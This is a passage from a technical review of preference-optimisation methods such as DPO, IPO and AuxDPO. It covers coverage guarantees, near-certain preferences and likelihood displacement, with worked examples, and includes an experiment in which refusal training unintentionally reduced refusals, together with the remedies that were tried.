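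The example depends on a zero probability, but a language model normally gives every sequence of tokens some positive probability. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object to two other features of the example. Its certain preference implies an unbounded reward, and it lets reward learning make arbitrarily large errors. They remove both features and still prove that DPO has no performance guarantee without "global coverage", which requires a constant C such that no policy gives any response more than C times its reference probability. Since a policy may always give the same response, every response must have a reference probability of at least 1/C. There can be 10^50 responses of just ten tokens, in which case C must be at least 10^50.

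RLHF needs such a bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. RLHF can enforce that limit because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, whereas DPO never samples from the policy. Song and colleagues add that the weaker condition can still be hard to meet, since a small KL divergence allows a very large increase in the probability of a rare response.

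These are worst-case results, and training may not reach the bad minimizers. Suppose each response in the background example has its own adjustable logit (the number that the softmax function turns into a probability). Gradient descent on the DPO loss raises the first logit, lowers the second by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged. Starting from the reference model, it stops at about (0.632, 0.190, 0.179), where J is 0.397, close to the best possible value.

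A neural network uses the same parameters to compute the probabilities of all responses, so training on two of them changes the probabilities of others. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks on 8 prompts and 8 possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, although that response was missing from the data. Their reward model made similar errors on missing responses, but PPO with a KL penalty kept the probabilities of those responses low. Song and colleagues propose adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh samples. On a summarization task, this hybrid had a higher win rate than DPO and stayed closer to the reference model.

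### Preferences that are nearly certain

Let h be the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected response:

h = log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) )

If a share p of people prefer the first response of a pair, the DPO loss is lowest at h = (1/β) log( p/(1 − p) ). With β = 0.1, h is 13.9 for p = 0.8 and 46 for p = 0.99. For p = 1, h is infinite however large β is, so the optimal policy never gives the rejected response. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences become more certain.

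People rarely all prefer the same response, but a small sample of them often does. If 80 percent of people prefer a response, three people chosen at random will all prefer it about half the time. With one label per pair, the observed preference rate is always 0 or 1.

The formula for the RLHF optimum has the same problem, since a preference with probability 1 requires an infinite difference in reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF works better in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite and leaves it underfitted. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, although stopping training early can partly replace it.

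Their alternative starts from a more general objective,

E[ Ψ( P(y beats y′) ) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed distribution μ, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, setting Ψ to the log-odds, log( p/(1 − p) ), gives the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. The log-odds rise by 2.2 when a win probability goes from 50 to 90 percent, and by 2.3 when it goes from 99 to 99.9 percent, so this objective values the second improvement slightly more than the first.

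Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses Ψ(p) = p instead, which cannot exceed 1. To get a loss that works on a fixed dataset, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues count each pair in both orders, with a target for h of 1/β when the first-listed response won and 0 when it lost. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of h, and the two squared errors combine, up to a constant and a factor of 2, into

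( h − 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.1, the target is 5, so even unanimous labels multiply the odds of the chosen response by only e^5, about 148. If 80 percent of the labels favor one response, the best value of h is 3, compared with 13.9 for DPO.

IPO does not solve the coverage problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that its loss has a unique minimum, but only if μ covers every response the reference model can give. Song and colleagues show that IPO needs global coverage, just as DPO does. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but does not keep either probability near its reference value.

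IPO's fixed target can also be too small to correct the reference model's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks the rejected response above the chosen one if the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is more than 1/(2β) higher than for the chosen one.

The IPO optimum also depends on which responses people compare. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives it as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference policy and the sampling distribution μ. For example, suppose people prefer A to B two-thirds of the time, but most comparisons set A or B against a response so bad that it nearly always loses. A and B then have almost the same average win rate, so IPO leaves their relative odds close to those under the reference policy. If the objective instead uses the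 log-odds of the preferences, and the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, μ adds only a constant and doesn't affect the optimum.

### Must the optimal policy favor the chosen response?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the equivalence rests on a hidden assumption, namely that the RLHF optimum gives the chosen response of every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. The formula for π* doesn't guarantee this. It implies

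log( π*(y_c|x) / π*(y_r|x) ) = log( π_ref(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) + ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )/β

so if the reference model favors the rejected response strongly enough, the optimum does too. Yang and colleagues state as a theorem that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if this never happens.

A case with two responses shows that the theorem is wrong as stated. Let the reference probabilities be (0.1, 0.9), let people choose the first response two-thirds of the time, and let β be 1. The RLHF optimum doubles the odds of the first response and gives about (0.18, 0.82), which violates the assumption. If the labels appear in their true proportions, the same policy minimizes the DPO loss. Yang and colleagues concede in their appendix that the substitution in the DPO derivation is valid whichever response π* favors.

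Their proof that the assumption is necessary considers only the case where all labels favor the same response. With such labels, increasing h always lowers the DPO loss, so no finite optimum exists. This also happens when the reference model favors the chosen response and the assumption holds, so the mismatch is caused by the unanimous labels, a problem Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already described.

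Yang and colleagues are right that DPO can reduce its loss while the policy still favors the rejected response. They report that 45.5 percent of pairs violate their assumption for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, but this figure depends on the scale of the reward. The reward term in the formula above averaged 0.20, which means a reward difference of 0.02. With a difference that small, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people would choose the better response only 50.5 percent of the time. Real preferences are probably stronger, in which case the reported violation rate is an overestimate.

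Their repair, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that directly favors chosen over rejected responses. After an approximation, this amounts to subtracting a margin inside the DPO loss:

γ ( 1/π_ref(y_c|x) + 1/π_ref(y_r|x) )

where γ sets the strength. CPO therefore has a different goal from RLHF and does not restore the original equivalence. The margin is also a strange quantity for a language model. A 300-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 10^−90, so its inverse is astronomically large. With margins of that size, every pair would get the same full weight in the gradient, and the weighting that Rafailov and colleagues consider important would be lost. Results with CPO did vary with γ, which suggests that the experiments used rescaled probabilities.

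On the Arena-Hard benchmark, CPO had a win rate of 32.6 percent, compared with 28.9 for DPO and 30.0 for SimPO, a method without a reference model. The 90 percent confidence intervals for CPO and SimPO overlap. CPO's advantage over DPO was larger when Yang and colleagues first made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. On AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark that uses a model as judge, the length-controlled win rates were then 24 to 28 percent for CPO and 15 to 18 percent for DPO.

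However, another of their experiments counts against the proposed explanation. They changed the DPO loss to treat the reference model as never favoring the rejected response. This removed the supposed cause of failure, but the length-controlled win rate was only 23.9 percent, compared with 34.0 percent for CPO, so the gain from CPO must come largely from something else.

### Models that cannot express the optimal policy

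Even with full coverage and unlimited labels in the right proportions, DPO and RLHF can disagree if the policy has too few parameters. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then looks for the best approximation to the true reward r* among the implicit rewards that the model can express. It minimizes

Σ n(y, y′) KL( P*(y beats y′) ‖ P_θ(y beats y′) )

where n(y, y′) is the number of times people compared the pair, P* is the true preference probability and P_θ is the one implied by the policy. If some policy's implicit reward matches r*, every term can be zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise the counts determine which errors DPO accepts.

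In their example, responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to (e^θ, e^−θ, 1). The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response has a probability of one-third. Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards are (βθ, −βθ, 0). Raising A's implicit reward relative to C's therefore lowers B's, although B is the best response.

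Suppose almost all comparisons are between A and C. People choose A over C at the rate implied by its reward lead of 1, and DPO matches that rate by setting βθ close to 1. The policy now favors A over B, and its expected reward is lower than before training. The table gives the results for β = 10.

| Policy | θ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.00 |
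| DPO, almost all comparisons between A and C | 0.100 | 0.367, 0.301, 0.332 | 1.97 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | −0.043 | 0.319, 0.348, 0.333 | 2.01 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.053 | 0.316, 0.351, 0.333 | 2.02 |

If the policy class contains the reference model, RLHF with the true reward cannot reduce the expected reward. The reference model has zero KL penalty, so another policy can be optimal only if its expected reward is higher by at least the size of its own penalty.

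The failure requires quite unbalanced data. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero at θ = 0 shows that DPO moves in the wrong direction only if

n(A, C) > 2 n(A, B) + 1.65 n(B, C)

If the other two comparisons are equally common, A against C must make up about 65 percent of the data. Still, the reference policy satisfies global coverage with a constant of 3. This example shows that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO when the policy class cannot express the true reward, although Song and colleagues describe it as both necessary and sufficient.

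Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO. They approximate both methods for large β, where the policy stays close to the reference. In this approximation, many different rewards lead to the same RLHF policy. In the example, the RLHF solution depends only on the difference between the rewards of A and B, so adding the same number to both, or any number to C's reward, does not change it. AuxDPO adds adjustable offsets of this kind to the implicit rewards and fits them together with θ. The offsets can account for the comparisons with C, so θ can match the difference of −1 between A and B. This gives θ = −0.5/β, or −0.05 for β = 10, regardless of the counts.

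For a real dataset of n pairs, AuxDPO trains 2n offsets, one for each response. The offsets would change the RLHF solution if the sum over responses of each offset times ∇ log π_ref(y|x) were not zero, so a penalty discourages nonzero sums.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. After training Llama 3.1 8B on the UltraFeedback preference data, they measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The base model answered 25.4 percent correctly, compared with 27.1 percent after DPO, 31.7 percent after IPO and 39.3 percent after AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in biology, history and law. They also tested whether the models gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. On this test, AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, but IPO beat AuxDPO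 in one.

It is doubtful that these gains come from the mechanism in the theory. The approximation assumes a large β and a policy that hardly changes, but language model training often uses β = 0.1, which allows large changes. The three-response example does not need the approximation, since its implicit rewards are exactly linear in θ, but it has only one parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters has far more parameters than a preference dataset has responses. In the same local approximation, such a model can generally match any set of rewards on the training responses, so fitting one training pair no longer requires fitting another less well, and the misfit remains only on other responses.

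Having more parameters than responses also causes a problem for AuxDPO, because the gradients in the penalty are then generally linearly independent, and the condition holds exactly only when every offset is zero. The implementation for large models deliberately keeps the offsets away from zero, so they can satisfy the condition only approximately. Gopalan and colleagues report a clear advantage over DPO when they train only the last layer or a small set of added parameters, which is where the theory predicts the most trouble for DPO. But they compare AuxDPO only with other methods that train directly on preference pairs, so it remains unknown whether AuxDPO brings a language model closer to the RLHF solution.

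## Why DPO lowers the probability of preferred responses

During DPO training, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses often both fall, and the rejected one falls further. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement, which they define as occurring when training reduces the loss but leaves the average log-probability of the chosen responses lower than at the start.

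The DPO loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, because training changes the loss only through the margin, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses. Suppose both log-probabilities start at −100, and training lowers the chosen response's to −110 and the rejected response's to −130. The chosen response is now about 22,000 times less likely, but the margin has grown from 0 to 20. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards now differ by 2, and the loss on this pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.127. The loss would have fallen by the same amount if the chosen response had risen to −80 and the rejected one had stayed at −100. The IPO and SLiC losses also depend only on the margin.

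Since the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, other responses must gain the probability that the chosen and rejected responses lose. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

The loss permits the fall but does not explain it. If each response has its own logit, as in the three-response example, a step on one pair changes the log-probability of the chosen response at a rate proportional to

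1 − π(y_c|x) + π(y_r|x)

which is never negative. Unless other comparisons reject the same response, the cause must therefore lie in parameters that affect several responses at once.

### Early explanations

Razin and colleagues review the first explanations, which appeared in early 2024. *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) attributed displacement to pairs of nearly identical responses, and showed in controlled settings that it can occur when only a few edits separate the chosen response from the rejected one. The form of the loss makes this plausible. The two responses have the same tokens in the same context up to the first difference, so those terms cancel. After that, the loss raises the probability of tokens in one context and lowers the probability of the same tokens in a nearly identical context.

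Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, also suspected that pairs of similar responses contribute to the displacement, along with limited model capacity and many training samples. They observed that more samples made the displacement worse.

In _From r to Q*_, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) pointed to the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO as an explanation. A short calculation supports this. Suppose the reference model has learned to imitate the chosen responses so well that they look like random samples from it. The average of log(π/π_ref) over such samples is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero when the policy π equals π_ref and negative otherwise. Any change from the reference model therefore lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

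### Training on one prompt with one-token responses

Razin and colleagues tested whether any of these conditions is necessary for displacement. They showed the model a statement, asked whether it would say such a thing, and had it answer with a single token. After a short supervised phase, they ran 100 steps of DPO with β = 0.1 on one prompt, with one chosen and one rejected token. They did this separately for ten random prompts per setting and kept only the runs in which the loss fell throughout. An 8-billion-parameter model has ample capacity for one prompt, and no other training samples can interfere.

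The chosen token's probability still fell at some point in every setting. The table shows the largest fall between any two steps, averaged over runs, and the net change in probability after all 100 steps.

| Model | Chosen, rejected | Largest fall | Net change after 100 steps | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 to 0.27 | +0.18 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | at most about +0.02 | Yes, yes |
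| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.77 | +0.71 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | +0.84 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | at most about +0.02 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | +0.86 | Maybe, No, Never |

The largest of these falls, for "Yes" in Llama-3-8B, was harmless. The probability of "Yes" rose by 0.53 in the first five steps, then moved to other spellings of the word, such as "yes" in lower case or with a leading space, which count as separate tokens.

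Most of the falls also came after a rise. In four of the six settings, the chosen token's probability ended well above where it started. Razin and colleagues define displacement by comparing the start and end of training, so by their definition, displacement had not occurred in those four settings after 100 steps.

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it answer "Yes", an effect that is clearest in OLMo-1B. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the top gainers in all eight runs that Razin and colleagues kept. By step 25, "no" with a leading space had gained the most, 0.90, and "Yes" was no longer among the top gainers. In Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, each token with a different meaning was a top gainer in only one or two runs, and only at step 5. The reversal is brief, but it may still matter because ordinary training does not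 return to the same pair 100 times, so the first few steps are closer to normal practice than the last.

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment without the supervised phase, and the probability of "Yes" in Llama-3-8B still fell from 0.94 to 0.10. With IPO instead of DPO, the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B fell from 0.88 to 0.01, but that of "Yes" in Llama-3-8B fell only from 0.99 to 0.95. So none of the causes proposed in the early explanations is necessary for a fall, though each may make it larger.

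### How the hidden state moves probability to other tokens

Razin and colleagues propose a theory about the model's last layer. A language model turns the text so far into a hidden embedding vector h. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own unembedding vector W_z, and the token's logit is the inner product ⟨W_z, h⟩.

In a real network, earlier layers compute h. Razin and colleagues simplify by treating each hidden embedding as a set of free parameters that training adjusts directly, along with the unembeddings. This is called the unconstrained features model. They also assume very small gradient steps. For one prompt with one-token responses, the log-probability of the chosen token then changes at a rate proportional to

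⟨W_c − W̄, W_c − W_r⟩ + ( 1 − π_c + π_r ) ‖h‖²

where c and r are the chosen and rejected tokens, and W̄ is the average of all unembeddings, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. The second term comes from changes to the unembeddings. It is the familiar push from the case with separate logits, multiplied by the squared length of h, and is never negative.

The first term comes from the movement of h. To widen the margin, training moves h in the direction W_c − W_r. This raises the logit of every token whose unembedding points that way, whether or not the token appears in the comparison. Written out, the first term is

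π_r ‖W_c − W_r‖² + Σ_z π_z ⟨W_c − W_z, W_c − W_r⟩

where the sum runs over all other tokens. It can be negative only if some other token lies further along the direction W_c − W_r than the chosen token does. This is more likely when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings, because subtracting W_r then removes much of what the direction has in common with W_c.

For example, suppose training can move only one coordinate of the hidden state, where the unembeddings are −2 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". The direction from "Never" to "No" is −2 − (−3) = +1, so it points the same way as "Yes". The rest of the hidden state stays fixed and accounts for the starting probabilities. A step of +1 along this coordinate changes each token's logit by its unembedding.

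| Token | Unembedding | Probability before | Factor before rescaling | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −2 | 0.85 | e^−2 ≈ 0.135 | 0.235 |
| Never (rejected) | −3 | 0.10 | e^−3 ≈ 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Yes | +2 | 0.05 | e^2 ≈ 7.39 | 0.755 |

The odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 8.5 to about 23, so the loss falls. But both tokens become less likely, and the most likely token is now "Yes", which was not in the comparison.

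This example keeps the unembeddings fixed. If training adjusts them too, the second term of the formula pushes the probability of "No" up. At the starting probabilities, the first term is −0.1 and the second is 0.25‖h‖², so "No" falls from the start only if ‖h‖² is below 0.4. With ‖h‖² = 1, "No" rises slightly at first, but "Yes" grows much faster, and "No" begins to fall around when "Yes" overtakes "Never". The theory can therefore produce a rise followed by a fall, as most of the experiments showed.

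Razin and colleagues offer one measurement to support their explanation for catastrophic cases. They split W_c − W_r into a part parallel to W_c and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular part was larger for all six combinations of model and token pair. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the parallel part had length 0.16 and the perpendicular part 3.14. Training therefore moves h largely in directions unrelated to the chosen token. This evidence is weak, because even two unrelated tokens would give equal parts if their unembeddings were perpendicular and of equal length. For "Sure" and "Yes" in Llama-3-8B, the parts were nearly equal, at 0.67 and 0.71. A stronger test would check whether the tokens that gained most were those whose unembeddings lie furthest along W_c − W_r.

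### Longer responses and the CHES score

Each position in a response has its own hidden embedding, but all positions share the same unembeddings. Lowering the probability of the rejected response changes these shared vectors, which also affects the probability of the chosen response. The effect is larger when the two responses have similar hidden embeddings.

In the formula for longer responses, this effect appears as a sum of inner products between the chosen response's hidden embeddings and the rejected response's, minus a sum of inner products among the chosen response's own. Each product has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the tokens and the model's predictions. Razin and colleagues found that, on average, over 69 percent of the coefficients were positive, and they replaced all of them with 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

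CHES(y_c, y_r) = ⟨H_c, H_r⟩ − ‖H_c‖²

H_c is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_r is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score should mean a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. Computing the score takes one forward pass over the data and no training.

To test it, Razin and colleagues ranked preference pairs from UltraFeedback by their scores and took five groups of 512 pairs, from the lowest-scoring to the highest-scoring. They trained a fresh copy of each model on each group for one pass (16 steps). Changes in the chosen responses' log-probabilities followed the order of the scores exactly, from a rise in the low-scoring groups to a sharp fall in the high-scoring ones. The result also held for a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, and for IPO.

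They then ranked the same data by edit distance, the measure Pal and colleagues had suggested. The groups showed no such pattern, and the chosen responses became more likely in nearly all of them. Nearly identical wording can cause displacement in a controlled setting, but it does not identify the problematic pairs in an ordinary dataset. The inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings did not identify them either.

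Part of the CHES score's success may come from response length. Razin and colleagues found that over 99 percent of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms. If all hidden embeddings were the same unit vector, a chosen response of three tokens and a rejected one of five would have a score of 15 − 9 = 6, and reversing the lengths would give 15 − 25 = −10. In the data, pairs with high scores often had a longer rejected response. Razin and colleagues also define a version that divides each sum by its number of terms, which gives 0 in both cases, but they used the original version to rank the groups. They did not compare the original version with the difference in length alone, so it is unclear how much the hidden embeddings add.

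### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how a training step on one example changes the model's predictions for other examples and responses. They describe a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely response moves probability to the output that was already most likely and lowers the probability of nearly all others. They use this to explain why running DPO for too long on off-policy data makes even the desired responses less likely.

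The effect follows from the softmax function. A gradient step of size η that lowers the log-probability of a response r reduces its logit by η(1 − π_r) and raises the logit of every other response z by ηπ_z, so the most probable of them gets the largest increase. Suppose one response has a probability of 0.80, the chosen one 0.15 and the rejected one 0.05. A step with η = 2 against the rejected response changes these to 0.950, 0.049 and 0.002. The chosen response loses two-thirds of its probability, which accounts for most of the leading response's gain.

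But DPO also pushes the chosen response up. With both pushes, the chosen logit rises by 2, the rejected one falls by 2 and the leading one stays the same. The chosen response's probability nearly quadruples to 0.579, while the leading response's becomes 0.418 and the rejected response's becomes 0.004. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen response's probability never falls in what they describe as Ren and Sutherland's setting, where responses are one token long and the hidden embedding is fixed. The chosen token's rate of change there is (1 − π_c + π_r)‖h‖², which cannot be negative. They conclude that the squeezing effect does not fully explain displacement and that the movement of the hidden embeddings matters.

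*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which extends the same framework to GRPO, instead states that the analysis of the squeezing effect used an unconstrained features model, in which the hidden embeddings can move. The proof would not apply to that model.

The proof also does not extend to longer responses, even with fixed hidden embeddings. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, each with a probability of 0.5 in every context, and let all contexts share one hidden embedding. The chosen response is A, and the rejected response is B A A A. DPO pushes A up once because it is the chosen response and once because it is the alternative to the rejected B, but pushes it down three times because it appears three times in the rejected response. A therefore becomes less likely in every context, which makes the chosen response less likely. The terms behind the CHES score also come from the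 shared unembeddings, so they would remain even if the hidden embeddings were fixed.

The squeezing effect should be strongest when the rejected response is already very unlikely. The step then lowers its logit by almost the maximum amount, but the response has little probability left to lose, and the step mainly concentrates the rest of the distribution. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, attributes the effect to such "easy negatives". It finds that the weighting factor in the DPO gradient often does not shrink enough to prevent the effect. One reason is that every pair starts with a factor of 1/2, even if the reference model already gives the rejected response almost no probability. After the chosen response gains a lead of 2 in implicit reward, the factor is still 0.12, about a quarter of its starting value.

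*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO gradient into a part that raises the probability of chosen responses and a part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. The second part had no clear influence on the model's final behavior on data similar to the training data, but its influence on dissimilar data appeared later in training. The probability removed from rejected responses could therefore go where checks on the training distribution would miss it.

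### Interference between training pairs

The single-prompt experiments show that one pair can be enough, but real datasets contain thousands. Razin and colleagues extend their formula to many prompts with one-token responses. A second pair, with chosen token c′ and rejected token r′, affects the first prompt's chosen token c in proportion to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings and to the coefficient

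[c = c′] − [c = r′] + π(r′|x) − π(c′|x)

where a bracket equals 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and x is the first prompt. If the second pair rejects the token that the first pair prefers, the coefficient is usually negative, as one would expect. But it can also be negative when the two pairs have no token in common. Suppose the first pair prefers "Yes" and the second prefers "Sure" to "Maybe". If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.10 and "Maybe" 0.02 after the first prompt, the coefficient is −0.08. Training on the second pair makes "Sure" more likely after the first prompt too, partly at the expense of "Yes". A single push of this size is small, but the inner products between prompts were all positive in the data that Razin and colleagues examined, so many such pushes can add up.

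*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) attributes the drop mainly to interference between responses. It first proves what one step of DPO would do if responses did not affect each other. A response becomes more likely if its win rate in the data is higher than the policy's implicit reward predicts, and less likely if it is lower. A response that appears once, as the chosen one, has won all its comparisons, so its probability should always rise. The theorem also implies that responses outside the data keep their probabilities, which can only be approximately true because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

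Kim and colleagues then took one gradient step on a single pair. The chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and most other responses hardly changed in probability, though one similar in meaning to the chosen response also became noticeably more likely. When they took one step on a whole dataset instead, many chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this at least partly to similarity in meaning between responses, which makes an update on one pair also change the probabilities of similar responses in other pairs. The comparison shows that something about training on many pairs together causes the fall, but they did not establish that similarity in meaning is responsible, because they did not compare datasets with more and less similar responses.

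*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* suggests a related kind of spillover, in which a fine-tuned model uses phrases or facts from the training response to one question to answer another. Its framework therefore covers interference between examples as well as the squeezing effect.

### Where the explanations disagree

All three accounts attribute the fall to updates that affect more than one response, but they differ on where the problem arises. Razin and colleagues argue that similarity between the two responses in a pair is enough to cause the fall. Kim and colleagues expect no fall from a single pair and attribute it to similarities across pairs. Their experiments are compatible, because Kim and colleagues took only one training step, and in most of the runs by Razin and colleagues the chosen token's probability also rose at first and fell only later.

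The accounts also differ on which tokens gain probability. The squeezing effect moves probability to whatever is already most likely, whereas the theory based on unembeddings moves it to tokens in the direction W_c − W_r, even if they were unlikely before. One of the runs without supervised fine-tuning distinguishes the accounts fairly clearly for single tokens. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" had risen by 0.88 on average after five steps, so no other token can have had an average probability above 0.12. By step 25, "certain" with a leading space had gained 0.93. By step 100, "Sure" was again the most likely token. The squeezing effect alone would have raised the probability of "Sure" further after step 5, because "Sure" was already the most likely token.

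The evidence is weaker in other settings. Razin and colleagues derive how fast probabilities change at a given moment, not where they end up, and the runs above show that the direction of change can reverse more than once. Their theory also assumes plain gradient descent, while their experiments used RMSProp, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's gradient. Finally, the theory treats hidden embeddings as free parameters, which leaves out the layers that compute them. All prompts share those layers, so they could also contribute to the interference that Kim and colleagues observed.

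For responses of ordinary length, the theory predicts a drop in the chosen response's probability better than it predicts which responses will gain probability. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for how the probability of any other response changes, but its coefficients can be positive or negative, and they found no general rule for which responses gain. A high CHES score can therefore indicate that a pair is likely to cause displacement, but not whether that displacement will be benign or catastrophic.

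## When the fall in probability does harm, and what reduces it

Whether likelihood displacement does harm depends on where the probability goes. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there. To show when it is catastrophic, they used the refusal of unsafe requests, because good and bad responses are easy to tell apart in that task.

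### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues started the experiment with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refuse most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. The refusal was the preferred response when the labels differed, and a reward model called PairRM picked the better response when they matched. The researchers used 85 percent of the prompts for DPO training and the rest for testing.

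Training lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama. The rate fell similarly on the test prompts.

For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Such a pair only teaches the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like the pair "No" and "Never" in the single-token experiments. The probability of both refusals can then fall, and some of the lost probability goes to responses that comply with the request. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so PairRM's preferences were not the cause. Training only on pairs of refusals also lowered the refusal rate. Training only on pairs of non-refusals did too, which is less surprising because the chosen response in those pairs is harmful.

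Razin and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, which should cause the least displacement. They used the length-normalized version of the score so that the filter would not favor pairs with long chosen responses.
- They trained on all the pairs but added a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which rewards the model for making the chosen response more likely.
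- They replaced the model's own responses with responses from a varied set of other models, which people had labeled.

All three prevented the fall in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more than the supervised term did. With the human-labeled responses, the chosen responses also became more likely.

Filtering requires discarding most of the data. It worked when Razin and colleagues kept up to 15 percent of the pairs, but the refusal rate fell when they kept more. The filter also tended to discard pairs in which both responses had the same label. Anyone who already has refusal labels could discard those pairs directly, so the score should be more useful for data without such labels. Razin and colleagues based the score on the theory of displacement but chose the cutoff by experiment.

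### Should chosen responses become more likely?

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the probability of chosen responses is a poor measure of training quality, even though displacement can be so harmful. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six hyperparameter settings for each. During training they measured the average log-probability per token of chosen responses in a validation set. They also had the models answer 433 new prompts, and used a reward model to compare the answers with those of other models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

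Checkpoints that gave the chosen responses a higher probability did not consistently have higher win rates. Larger margins between chosen and rejected responses did not reliably help either, and very large margins were associated with worse answers, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps. Higher probabilities were associated with better recall of facts, but slightly lower probabilities were associated with more varied answers and better results on new prompts.

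The probability of chosen responses can still fall too far. Shi and colleagues give two warning signs, both based on the ten most probable tokens at each position. The first is that the entropy over these tokens falls while chosen responses lose probability, which indicates that other tokens are becoming dominant. The second is that the ten tokens' combined probability falls, which makes the output more random.

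These results are correlations across checkpoints that also differ in training time and hyperparameters, and the judge was a reward model, which has its own biases. But the results are reasonable to expect, because the responses in UltraFeedback, one of the two training datasets, come from other language models, and a policy can learn to write better ones. When it does, the chosen responses become less likely because the policy has improved.

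The situation is different when the chosen response is a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* that plain DPO lowered the probability of such solutions, while a modified loss raised it and gave much better accuracy.

### The balance between raising and lowering

Most remedies change how strongly the loss raises the chosen response compared with how strongly it lowers the rejected one. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, make this comparison exact. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. For a loss that depends only on these log-probabilities, a step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction

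w_c g_c − w_r g_r

where the weights w_c and w_r depend on the loss. In DPO they are equal. For very small steps, the chosen response's log-probability changes at the rate

w_c ‖g_c‖² − w_r ⟨g_c, g_r⟩

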